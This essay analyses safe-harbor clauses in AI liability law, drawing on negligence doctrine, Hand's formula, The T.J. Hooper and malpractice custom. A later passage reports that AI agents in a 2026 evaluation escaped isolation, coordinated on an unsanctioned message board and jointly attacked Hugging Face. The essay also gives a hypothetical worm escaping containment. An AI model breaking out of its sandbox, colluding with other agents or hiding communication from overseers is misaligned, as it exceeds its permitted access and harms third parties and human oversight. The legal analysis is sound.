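# Safe harbor clauses based on industry practice and their effect on AI safety standards

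## How a safe harbor clause works and what it could do to safety

A safe harbor clause in a law reduces or removes liability for anyone who meets a stated condition. In AI bills, the typical clause excuses a developer, wholly or partly, from paying for harm its system caused if the developer had followed "reasonable", "recognized" or "industry-standard" safety practice. Most of these bills concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Recent laws usually identify them by whether they use more than 10^26 computing operations in training.

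A safe harbor clause's benchmark is what it tells a firm to match. The benchmark is a floor if missing it counts against the firm, and a ceiling if meeting it ends the inquiry. A ceiling gives firms below it a reason to improve until they qualify for protection, but removes one reason for firms above it to stay there. If enough of those firms reduce their safety efforts, safety settles at the level the industry had reached when the legislature passed the clause, an outcome known as lock-in. The same clause can raise safety at some firms and lower it at others. Which effect is larger depends on how strong the protection is, who can change the benchmark, and why firms were spending money on safety before the clause passed.

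### Negligence and reasonable care

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system mostly have to rely on tort law, the largely judge-made state law under which injured people sue for compensation. The usual claim is negligence, under which anyone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care must pay for it. Reasonable care is the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances.

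van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give a hypothetical case. Researchers at a company prompt a new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. To win, the owners of those machines would have to show that the containment fell below reasonable care and that this caused their losses. If the containment was reasonable and the worm got out anyway, the company owes nothing in negligence. (Under strict liability it would owe compensation however careful it had been, but courts keep that rule for activities like storing explosives and for parts of product law, and they rarely lengthen the list.)

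There is little if any case law on general-purpose AI, so a developer has to guess what a jury several years from now will consider reasonable containment for such a model. Much of the appeal of a safe harbor is that it would reduce this uncertainty.

Ordinary tort law already gives some weight to custom (what other firms do) and to published rules and standards. A firm that ignored its industry's safety standards will usually struggle to show that it took care, but van der Merwe and colleagues write that complying with regulation is "simply evidence of reasonable care, not a safe harbor". Courts have mostly taken the same view of custom since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 ruling about tugboats.

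### Four strengths of protection

A legislature can make compliance count for more than that. The table sets out the options from weakest to strongest.

| Effect of meeting the benchmark | What the developer must show | What the injured person can still argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of care | That it met the benchmark | That reasonable care required more |
| Rebuttable presumption | That it met the benchmark; the court must then accept that it took care unless the other side disproves it | That the developer was careless all the same, with the burden of proof now on the injured person |
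| Affirmative defense | That it met the benchmark, with the burden of proof on the developer | Only that the developer did not really meet it |
| Full immunity | That the clause covers it | Nothing, apart from exceptions in the clause |

The largest increase in protection is from the second row to the third. Under a presumption, a jury may still hear that the benchmark was too low, while an affirmative defense leaves only compliance in dispute. The ranking is a rule of thumb, because a vague benchmark can make an affirmative defense expensive to prove, and a presumption that the other side can rebut only on narrow grounds may protect a developer better. Presumptions can also work against defendants. Parisi and Frezza describe jurisdictions that presume negligence for certain torts and leave defendants to prove their diligence.

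Full immunity can be conditional or unconditional. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online platforms broad, unconditional protection from liability for what their users post. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a similar shield would be a mistake for frontier AI. They are more open to conditional shields but worry that these too could "ossify" safety practice while the field is still learning what works.

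*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviewed 107 cases that discussed industry standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive unless a statute made it so. In one, the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider a carmaker's compliance with regulations and industry standards, but held that this did not rule out liability. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in 2023, holding that a manufacturer accused of a defective design may not use its compliance to show that the product was safe, because the question is about the product and not the manufacturer's conduct. The sample is not comprehensive, and Hurwitz and Lu wrote the survey with help from ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of a pattern than of a precise rate.

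### Who controls the benchmark

A clause can point to four kinds of benchmark, and the people who can raise or lower them are different in each case.

Industry practice is what firms in the field do, so the firms control it jointly, and it changes when enough of them change. Whether they can be trusted with that control depends partly on who gets hurt. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) contrasts the 1932 ruling with Judge Richard Posner's 1993 opinion in *Rodi Yachts*. Customers can demand safety and pay for it, so an industry that serves them has some reason to reach a sensible level of safety by itself. Strangers can't bargain this way, so courts are plainly right to reject industry practice as a defense when the victims are strangers, as the owners of those worm-infected machines would be.

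A written standard is a published document that sets out what to do, such as those of NIST, the US standards agency, or ISO, the international standards body. The publisher controls the text, but industry employees often sit on the drafting committees. In a Wisconsin case that Hurwitz and Lu cite, the court noted evidence that the committee behind a voluntary standard might not have been a broad cross-section of the people affected. A clause can also refer to a developer's own frontier AI framework (a published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks), in which case the developer writes the standard it is judged against.

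Legislatures and agencies set government rules. Firms can lobby over these rules but cannot change them directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that regulators often know less than the companies they oversee and may not keep pace with the technology.

The last kind is a certifier's approval. Under some AI bills, the certifier would be an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to check a developer's safety measures. This organization would make the day-to-day decisions about which measures pass. The state would control only its license, while developers would control its income where they pay its fees.

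### Hand's formula

To see what a shield changes, it helps to know how a court might decide the question without one. The best-known test comes from Learned Hand, the judge who also decided the tugboat case, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose off Manhattan, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but the attendant who should have raised the alarm had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the loss *L* if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

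*B* < *P* × *L*.

Judge Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner recovered only part of its damages. He was less sure about the night, when the custom of the harbor may have been to leave barges unattended, and he left open whether that custom should control. Even the author of the formula therefore allowed that industry practice might sometimes decide whether an owner was negligent.

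Few safeguards remove a risk completely, so the comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the reduction in *P* × *L*. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.4%. Without it, expected harm is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. With it, expected harm is $40 million. The safeguard reduces expected harm by $60 million a year and costs $40 million, so omitting it is negligent.

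If courts apply the formula correctly, installing the safeguard is also cheaper for the developer on average. A developer that omits it has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million a year. One that installs it spends $40 million and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, because it took due care.

If a clause shields from liability any developer whose safeguards match industry practice, and no rival has installed this safeguard, the developer can omit it and still be protected. The developer keeps its $40 million, and the public bears an extra $60 million of expected harm every year. Each rival has the same incentive, so even without coordination the practice never changes and every developer continues to qualify for the safe harbor.

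### Five developers

Developers in real industries spend different amounts on safeguards. For example, five developers might spend $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $60 million a year on a safeguard, $160 million in total, under a clause that shields any developer spending at least the median of $30 million.

Without the clause, spending another 20 million would only somewhat improve the lowest spender's odds in front of a jury, but the clause makes its legal protection certain. The bottom two therefore have good reason to move up to 30 million, and the top two no longer gain any legal protection by spending more than that. The table shows where this could lead, along with the results of a shield set at the highest spender's level.

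| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E | Total ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clause | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| Shield at the median, only A and B move | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 190 |
| Shield at the median, all converge | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Shield at the highest, all climb | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Shield at the highest, only E moves | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 140 |

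If the safe harbor is set at the median, A and B together add 30 million in spending, while D and E together spend 40 million above the median and could cut that excess. Total spending falls only if D and E cut more than 30 million.

Total spending is a crude measure of safety, however, because the first dollars a developer spends usually reduce harm more than the last. Suppose a developer's expected harm, in millions of dollars a year, equals 3,600 divided by its spending in millions, so that doubling the spending halves the harm. The five developers then cause harms of 360, 180, 120, 90 and 60, for a total of 810. If they all converge on spending 30, each causes 120 and the total falls to 600. The industry spends $10 million less and causes $210 million less harm, because the improvement at the bottom outweighs the decline at the top, which a critic of safe harbors who looks only at the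 leaders will miss.

But this comparison makes the clause look better than it is. Under Hand's formula, each developer should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of harm, which happens at 60 with this harm curve. At 30, where the developers converge, another dollar would still prevent about four dollars of harm. A court free to apply the formula would find all five negligent, but the shield prevents it from doing so. If all five spent 60, total harm would be 300, half the total under the median shield.

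The calculation also treats the five firms as equally dangerous. Suppose E has the most capable models and poses six times the risk of the others at any given level of spending. Then E's cut from 60 to 30 adds 360 million in expected harm and D's smaller cut adds 30 million, while the improvements at A and B remove only 300 million. Convergence makes the public worse off whenever E poses more than four and a half times the risk of the others. The disagreement over median-type benchmarks in AI seems to me to be mainly about whether most of the danger comes from the careless firms or the most capable ones.

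The median will not rise by itself either. If all five developers are at 30 and one moves up to 50, the median is still 30. It rises only when at least three move up, and none has a legal reason to go first.

Setting the safe harbor at the highest spender's level would solve the problem if every company raised its spending to 60 million. But A would have to spend another 50 million, and it may prefer to remain under ordinary negligence, where it is no worse off than before. E's own spending sets the benchmark, so E can cut from 60 million to 40 million, tie with D and stay fully protected. If the others don't change their spending, the total drops to 140 million.

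If E is much richer than its rivals, it might instead raise its spending to $90 million. Any rival that wants the safe harbor's protection would then have to spend the same amount, which is a far heavier burden for a small company. Some of that money might improve safety, but some might go to procedures that mainly benefit E because few rivals can afford them.

### What the model assumes

These examples make three assumptions, any of which could be false: developers spend on safety because of liability, everyone can see what industry practice is, and developers can pay what they owe.

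Developers also spend on safety to keep customers, recruit researchers, satisfy regulators, or because they are afraid of what they are building. If E spends 60 for those reasons, it will keep spending 60 under any clause, and only the improvement at the bottom remains. But if lawsuits hardly worry developers, that improvement disappears too, because nobody will pay 20 million for protection from lawsuits they don't fear. The threat may be weak. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief, that some courts may treat misuse by outsiders as unforeseeable, and that most viable claims settle while the rest can take years.

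If developers keep their safeguards confidential, neither courts nor rivals can tell what the median practice is. Negligence law can make this worse, because a developer may avoid investigating or writing down a risk for fear that the record will help a plaintiff. A safe harbor might help, since a developer that claims the protection has to show what it did.

A safe harbor benchmark based on spending is easy to measure but a poor guide to protection. In the 2013 version of *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni argue that the standard of care should depend mainly on the safety a party achieves, not on what it spends, so that whoever pays for an innovation also gets the benefit. Under a benchmark of $30 million in spending, a developer that found a way to provide the same protection for $15 million would lose its safe harbor. Benchmarks based on documents have a similar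 weakness, because companies can produce paperwork instead of safety. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) calls this "accountability theatre."

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) addresses the third assumption by modeling parties that cannot pay in full what they owe. If the developer considering the $40 million safeguard has only $3 billion in assets, omitting it creates an expected loss of at most 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer omits it with or without the shield. Liability for negligence makes the safeguard worth installing only if the developer has more than $4 billion to lose. Under strict liability the threshold is higher, about $6.7 billion, because the developer would still pay for accidents the safeguard fails to prevent and so gains less by installing it.

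Liability is a weak incentive to prevent harms far larger than a firm's assets, so a safe harbor clause does little to weaken it further. The choice of clause matters most for losses large enough to sue over but small enough for the firm to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that regulation has to deal with anything larger. Compulsory insurance is another option, and American law has required it for civilian nuclear power since the 1957 Price-Anderson Act. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements tend to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. Insurers also usually cap what they will pay, so the same problem remains for losses above the cap.

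### Does reliance on custom penalize new precautions?

A better safeguard often replaces something a developer already does instead of adding to it. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that tort law discourages such replacements because courts judge people by custom. They write that this reliance "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators of conventional technologies."

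In the main example, a physician named Jane invents a new way to stabilize the heads of patients with back injuries. Out of a thousand patients, her method leaves 20 with permanent spinal damage, while the customary method injures 50 and costs the same, so everyone should switch. But a physician who followed custom can cite it as a defense and may well defeat all 50 claims, while Jane departed from custom and may lose all 20. If each injury is worth $1 million in damages, Jane could owe $20 million for using the safer method, and a physician using the customary one could owe nothing.

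Rules of evidence add to the effect because many state courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which hurts a defendant who used a new method. Parchomovsky and Stein expect some inventors to give up, some to finish their inventions but never sell them, and others to stick to small improvements on conventional designs. They accept that custom makes fact-finding easier, protects defendants from the whims of juries and keeps verdicts consistent, but they think these benefits are small compared with the value of the lost innovations.

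The example assumes that following custom protects the conventional physician from liability, but outside medicine, custom usually does not give that protection. In the cases Hurwitz and Lu reviewed, plaintiffs could argue that following an industry standard was not enough, so the firm with the worse method does not escape all fifty claims. Henderson (2016), in *Tort vs. Technology*, argues more broadly that American tort law is fairly favorable to new technology. Negligence law allows risks that are reasonable on balance, and courts refuse to judge a decision by what became known only later. He bases his argument on legal doctrine and acknowledges that he did not measure the effect on firms. Jane's problem also does not arise for a developer that keeps every customary safeguard and adds another, since it still follows custom.

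I find the reply persuasive for ordinary negligence law but much less so for safe harbor clauses. It depends on courts being free to look past custom, and a clause that makes industry practice an affirmative defense removes that freedom when the developer has followed custom. That developer is certain to win, while one that replaces a customary test with a better one loses the clause's protection and must defend itself under the old rules.

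Parchomovsky and Stein propose two remedies. One, which they call "equalizing down", is to end custom's privileged status and have courts weigh costs and benefits directly. The other, "equalizing up", is to keep the custom rules and give innovations the same status. In the published version of their paper, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) suggest adjusting the standard of care more finely, moving it up or down according to whether a new technology reduces or increases expected harm. The nearest equivalent in an AI bill would be a clause that also protects a developer whose substitute is at least as safe as the usual practice. But the developer would then have to prove in court that its approach was safe, which it wanted the safe harbor to spare it from doing.

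## The T.J. Hooper and industry practice as evidence of care

Lawyers usually treat *The T.J. Hooper* as the source of American courts' freedom to depart from industry custom. In that tugboat case, Hand wrote that a whole industry can be negligent. The two courts that heard the case reached the same result but disagreed about what the industry's practice was. Courts could have the same disagreement under any AI law that uses industry practice as its benchmark.

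### Two tugs in a gale

On March 7, 1928, the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three coal barges. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter, in fair weather around midnight on March 8. By noon the next day they were near Atlantic City in a gale. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, the pumps failed, and both barges sank on March 10 after their crews got off safely.

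Four other tugs with similar tows left Virginia the same afternoon, and all four put in at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had heard weather forecasts by radio, which the government broadcast from Arlington at ten in the morning and ten at night. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) doubted that the morning forecast would have been enough to send a tug into shelter, but the evening one predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong". The Montrose and the Hooper received neither forecast because their masters' own radios, one of them home-made, did not work properly. The master of the Montrose admitted that he would certainly have put in if he had heard the reports.

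The evidence that a working radio would have prevented the loss was unusually strong, because four other crews had faced the same choice on the same day. The owners of the worm-infected machines in van der Merwe and colleagues' example would have no such comparison.

Because both barges were unfit for a March gale, the barge owner shared liability for the lost coal with the tug owner and recovered only half its damages for the barges.

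### Who had a radio

The trial judge, Coxe, thought that the two tugs had fallen behind their industry. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, he relied on the master of one of the sheltering tugs, who estimated that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had radios. Coxe concluded that carrying a radio was almost a universal practice and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply working sets. On this reading, this is an ordinary case about a firm that did less than its competitors.

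Hand agreed with the result but rejected the finding about custom. He wrote that "one line alone" equipped its tugs with radios, while elsewhere the masters brought their own, which were "partly a toy". The two judges differed because Coxe had counted the tugs with a radio on board, which were nine in ten, while Hand counted the owners who provided one and found a single company.

The tug owner could therefore argue that nearly every other owner had done the same. Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the standard of reasonable care, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

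The famous passage goes further than the decision required because, as Hand went on to say, there was no custom at all about radios. Some tugs had them and others did not, so a court could at least say that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack." He reasoned that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that a tug towing half a mile of coal barges had little power to maneuver and no other way to learn what the forecasters knew. He later turned roughly these considerations into his formula.

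This narrower ground may matter more for AI than the famous sentence. A handful of companies dominate frontier development, so their practices will often differ, and each company is a large part of the industry. Under Hand's reasoning, if one developer adopts a cheap and effective safeguard, a court may find the others careless for not adopting it.

The lack of a statute requiring a radio did not help the tug owner either. Federal law required radio equipment only on larger passenger-carrying steamers, and Hand thought the statute irrelevant because it concerned transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for getting news. A court would probably also reject a developer's defense that no law required a particular test.

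### An older rule

Hand cited several earlier decisions, including a Supreme Court case about a railroad brakeman named Behymer. On February 7, 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor ordered Behymer, who had been in the job for about three months, onto some ice-covered freight cars to release their brakes. The engine moved the cars to the main track and stopped suddenly. The jolt threw him off balance, a projecting nail caught the bottom of his trousers, and he fell between the cars.

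In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, the railroad wanted the trial court to rule that its liability depended on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. The court instead asked the jury whether the railroad had used ordinary care, and Holmes (1903) approved. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," he wrote, but the test is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

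Holmes, unlike Hand, was concerned with a sensible custom that becomes careless in unusual conditions. He accepted that freight trains bump and jerk and that brakemen ordinarily can't complain of it. But the railroad knew about the ice and the man on the roof, and a jury could find that it then had a duty to stop gently. An AI developer that ran the usual tests on a new model, got alarming results and released it on the usual schedule would be in the railroad's position.

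### Why departing from practice counts for more

Injured people can also use custom as evidence of negligence. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco's glass bathtub door shattered as he slid it open, cutting him badly. It looked like safety glass but was ordinary glass. Expert testimony for Trimarco showed that shatterproof material had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since at least the early 1950s. The landlords' managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords installing glass in these enclosures had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury awarded $240,000, after a 40% reduction for Trimarco's carelessness. An appeals court then dismissed the case because nobody had warned the landlords of the danger.

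In *Trimarco v. Klein*, New York's highest court disagreed, finding the evidence of custom sufficient to support the verdict (Fuchsberg, 1982). Fuchsberg wrote that conforming to accepted practice "may establish due care" and that ignoring it "may serve to establish liability". The practice need not be universal, but it must be well enough defined that the defendant knew of it or should have. Custom is not necessarily conclusive either way, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else."

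The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, takes the same approach in section 13. As Open Casebook quotes it, compliance with custom is evidence that conduct is not negligent "but does not preclude a finding of negligence." According to a comment to the section, compliance confirms that someone "has behaved in an ordinary way."

That comment explains why, in practice, departing from industry custom is stronger evidence of negligence than following it is of care. Suppose four of five developers test new models for the ability to write malware before release. If the fifth skips the test and its model then writes a destructive worm, the conduct of the other four shows a jury that the danger was known and that companies in the same business could afford to check for it. The fifth developer would need a strong explanation for skipping the test. If all five run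 the same test and the harm happens anyway, their shared practice shows only that the defendant behaved like its competitors. The injured person can still argue that a better test was available, or that this model had given unusual warning signs.

Following industry practice can still help a defendant show reasonable care. Hand thought common prudence was good enough in most cases, and a jury may well agree if it hears that every competent firm did the same. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published on NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs or standards is evidence of ordinary care but "not conclusive".

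One safer competitor doesn't automatically make everyone else negligent, either. The trial judge in Trimarco's case told the jury that another landlord's safer practice "does not establish a standard", and Fuchsberg approved the instruction. This is in some tension with Hand's remark that the owners without radios were too slack. Part of the explanation may be that Hand was reviewing an admiralty case, which a judge had decided without a jury, so the judges could weigh the value of a radio themselves.

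Trimarco nevertheless needed a second trial on liability, because the first jury had heard about a New York statute that required safety glass only in enclosures installed from July 1973 onward. His door was older, and the court held that mentioning the statute had prejudiced the landlords. AI laws that apply only above a computing threshold could raise the same problem. A developer below the threshold could cite the case to argue that a jury should not hear about duties that never applied to it.

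### What 107 decisions show

These are a few leading opinions, and lower courts might defer to industry standards more than the opinions suggest. Hurwitz and Lu's survey is a rough check on this. It found that compliance almost never settles a case without a supporting statute. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", along with references to particular standards bodies, then read the results and kept the 107 decisions that discussed standards in substance.

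They summarized each case, outlined the analysis, and gave both to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with instructions to look for further patterns and draft the text, which Hurwitz then revised. The prompts they disclose include one asking the model whether it was making anything up and another telling it that at least one of its citations was wrong.

The paper contains some errors. One footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand's tugboat opinion, which does not contain it. Another cites a case called *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which combines the names of two separate cases in the sample. The paper also says the custom in *The T.J. Hooper* was not to carry radios, which neither court found. These errors are a reason to check any single case before relying on it, but they do little to weaken the main finding, which the leading opinions and the Restatement also support.

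The method of selection matters more, because published decisions that discuss standards come mostly from cases in which the parties fought about them. If an injured person's lawyer turns down a case because the company followed every relevant standard, or accepts a small settlement for that reason, the case never enters the sample. So compliance probably helps defendants more than the survey suggests.

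Courts in the sample treated private standards differently from legal requirements. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, a 2022 case against a Michigan utility, the judge treated the electrical industry's safety code and the company's internal standards only as evidence of care. A condition in the company's federal permit carried more weight, because breaking such a legal requirement can establish carelessness by itself. The same year, a Washington appeals court called compliance with regulations relevant but refused to let them set the standard of care.

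The date of a standard also matters. Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. But a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible when the defendant built its machine. Both questions will come up often for AI developers because they revise their safeguards every few months. A safeguard introduced in June may show that it was feasible in January without showing that anyone knew then that it was needed.

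Compliance with relevant standards protects defendants most against claims for punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse to award these when the defendant met the relevant standards. In 2015, for example, a federal court refused them in a case against the maker of a forklift that complied with both workplace-safety and industry standards.

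### AI standards as evidence

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards the same way, and with more suspicion at first. Courts give weight to a custom because it reflects experience. Safety standards for railroads and cars came after decades of accidents, so they recorded what engineers had learned. Governments and companies are writing AI standards before such a record exists.

They predict that AI standards will instead reach juries mainly through expert witnesses. A jury can't judge for itself whether a model's safety training was reasonable, so each side will hire an expert, and the experts will need a standard to measure the training against. One might cite NIST's risk framework and the other an international standard for managing AI. The judge will have to decide whether each document applies to the defendant, since one written for companies that deploy AI may not fit a company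 that trains it. Both documents describe how an organization should manage risk, so proving compliance would largely mean producing records and audit trails.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an early example from the litigation over Tesla's Autopilot, the plaintiffs tried to stop Tesla from mentioning an engineering standard that sorts driving systems by level of automation. Tesla wanted to use the standard to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The judge allowed it, and in August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The case shows a court admitting a technical standard and leaving the jury to decide what to make of it. It doesn't show how much weight a jury would give to real compliance, because that standard is a set of definitions and not a safety code.

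The prediction could fail if judges find AI cases too open-ended. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that courts facing an inquiry with no obvious limits may be tempted to treat a widely recognized framework as good enough. But they argue that courts have less reason to defer to AI engineers than to doctors, because AI engineers are not a licensed profession that polices itself. Settlements may also delay an answer. A federal judge let key claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward in May 2025, but the parties had reportedly settled by January 2026.

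### The cost of knowing

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence over strict liability and product liability as the main rule for frontier AI. Negligence is general enough to cover a single model that may write software, help scientists and serve customers. It also takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders.

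An injured person must normally produce evidence of what the developer did wrong, which is hard when few outsiders know how it built and tested the model. Ramakrishnan would let the case go to a jury without such evidence if the model did something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. A developer could presumably still tell the jury that it had followed industry practice, but could no longer end the case early just because nobody had identified a departure from that practice.

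Ramakrishnan worries most that tort law discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This is especially harmful in AI because the public depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse", and that governments or neutral outside experts need the power to ensure that developers look for risks.

The problem is worse for some risks than others. Once most developers test for a danger, a developer that skips the test departs from custom, which gives the plaintiff strong evidence. Developers are most tempted not to look for dangers that nobody tests for yet, and Hand's rule is also weakest for those dangers. In 1928 anyone could buy radios, the government broadcast the forecasts, and one line of tugs had already equipped its boats with them. But if no developer has studied a risk, the plaintiff has no careful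 competitor to compare the defendant with and must prove the value of a precaution that nobody has tried.

Written safety policies create a milder version of the same incentive. In one Massachusetts case that Hurwitz and Lu cite, a company's departure from its own safety practice could count as evidence of negligence. A developer that promises more than its rivals therefore gives plaintiffs more commitments to hold it to. The risk is limited because courts usually treat a voluntary policy as a legal duty only if someone relied on it or if breaking it increased the danger.

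### The suits against OpenAI

Two suits by state governments may test these rules on a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A coalition demanding answers from OpenAI blamed inadequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered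 the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Foreseeability of the harm and adequacy of the safeguards are also central to a negligence case, and industry practice is relevant to both. OpenAI could show that other developers isolate their agents in much the same way during tests. Under Hand's rule, a court would consider this but still ask whether better isolation was available at a reasonable cost, and California could point to any developer that does more. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the risk was unknown, since it had meant to isolate the agents. The tugs in 1928 also had radios aboard, and the court's decision depended on the fact that the radios didn't work.

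California may be able to avoid the argument about custom. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI the year before, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI broke such a commitment, its competitors' practices would hardly matter. Bonta also said in September that he was watching the industry's compliance with various laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy, and a court applying those laws may not have to decide what ordinary care requires.

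Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on June 1, 2026, raises that question. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, two of them for negligence and two for product liability. Florida accuses the company of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). If Florida proves this, evidence that other chatbot companies behaved similarly would do little to help OpenAI, for the same reason that the usual way of stopping a train did not protect the railroad. But the accusation illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry, because a company that had never looked for the harm would have left fewer warnings to find.

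### What a statutory shield takes away

If Congress had passed a law in 1927 giving tug owners an affirmative defense for following industry practice, the outcome of The T.J. Hooper would have depended on how the court measured that practice. By Hand's count, only one line supplied radios, so the owner of the Montrose and the Hooper had followed industry practice and would have won, even though Hand thought the other lines were too slack. By Coxe's count, nine tugs in ten had a radio and these two had none that worked, so the owner would still have lost. An AI clause that protects "industry practice" without defining it leaves the same uncertainty, since a court could count all the developers that run a given test or only those that run it properly.

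A safe harbor would also weaken the legal effect that one careful firm has on the others. Under the ordinary rule, the tug line that bought radios made every other line easier to sue. In the earlier example of five developers, E spends $60 million, and an injured person can use that as evidence that any of the others could have done more. If a clause protects every developer that spends at least the median of $30 million, that evidence no longer helps against C and D. It still helps against A and B, but only until they reach the median.

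The loss is smaller than it looks if few such cases reach judgment. A safe harbor could also make developers less afraid to study new dangers, provided the protection doesn't depend on what they find.

The effect of a safe harbor also depends on the form of protection it offers. Hand's argument would still apply if the clause created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A clause that only ruled out punitive damages would change the least, because courts already tend to refuse them when a company has met the relevant standards.

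## Medical malpractice, where professional custom set the legal standard

Hand's rule has one large exception, medical malpractice. For most of the twentieth century, American courts did not let a jury find a doctor negligent for treating a patient the way other doctors would have. This gave doctors roughly the protection that an affirmative defense for following industry practice would give AI developers. States later changed whose practice counted as the standard. Because they did so in different years, economists could use hospital records to measure the effect on care.

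### Why courts deferred to doctors

Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that the jury in a malpractice case may decide only whether the doctor departed from customary practice, not whether the custom itself was reasonable. Expert witnesses normally have to tell the jury what the custom is. A doctor can also rely on a minority "school of thought" that most colleagues reject, and many states require a member of the profession to certify that a claim has merit before it can be heard.

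Choi thinks deference to professional custom makes sense when uncertain science forces practitioners to use a lot of judgment and makes bad outcomes common, but society needs the service anyway. Even careful doctors lose patients, and a juror looking back at a death can usually find something that someone might have done differently. If juries were free to blame doctors for all such deaths, the public might lose faith in a service it needs.

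He also rejects the common belief that the rule rewards doctors for their high standards. Courts adopted it when medicine was a quarrelsome occupation with little prestige. The rule also does not demand more than ordinary care. A profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would, and in either case its own standard applies.

### From local to national custom

The custom standard did not specify which doctors' practices counted. States traditionally compared a doctor with others in the same area, an approach called the locality rule. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) studies what happened when states replaced this rule with a national standard. According to the paper's appendix, the locality rule required doctors to follow the practices of local physicians, and an injured patient had to find a local physician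 to testify about those practices, often against a colleague.

Most states dropped the locality rule in the second half of the twentieth century. Between 1979 and 2005, thirteen states and the District of Columbia adopted a national standard, from Alabama in 1980 to Delaware in 1999. Medical practice varied widely between regions, so switching from local to national custom could sharply change what the law expected of a doctor without changing the courts, the insurers or the size of awards.

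Frakes compared state and national rates of various obstetric and cardiac treatments and diagnostic procedures. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its rates and the nation's shrank by 30 to 50 percent. In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes found that county surgery rates also converged on national rates, and more strongly in rural counties.

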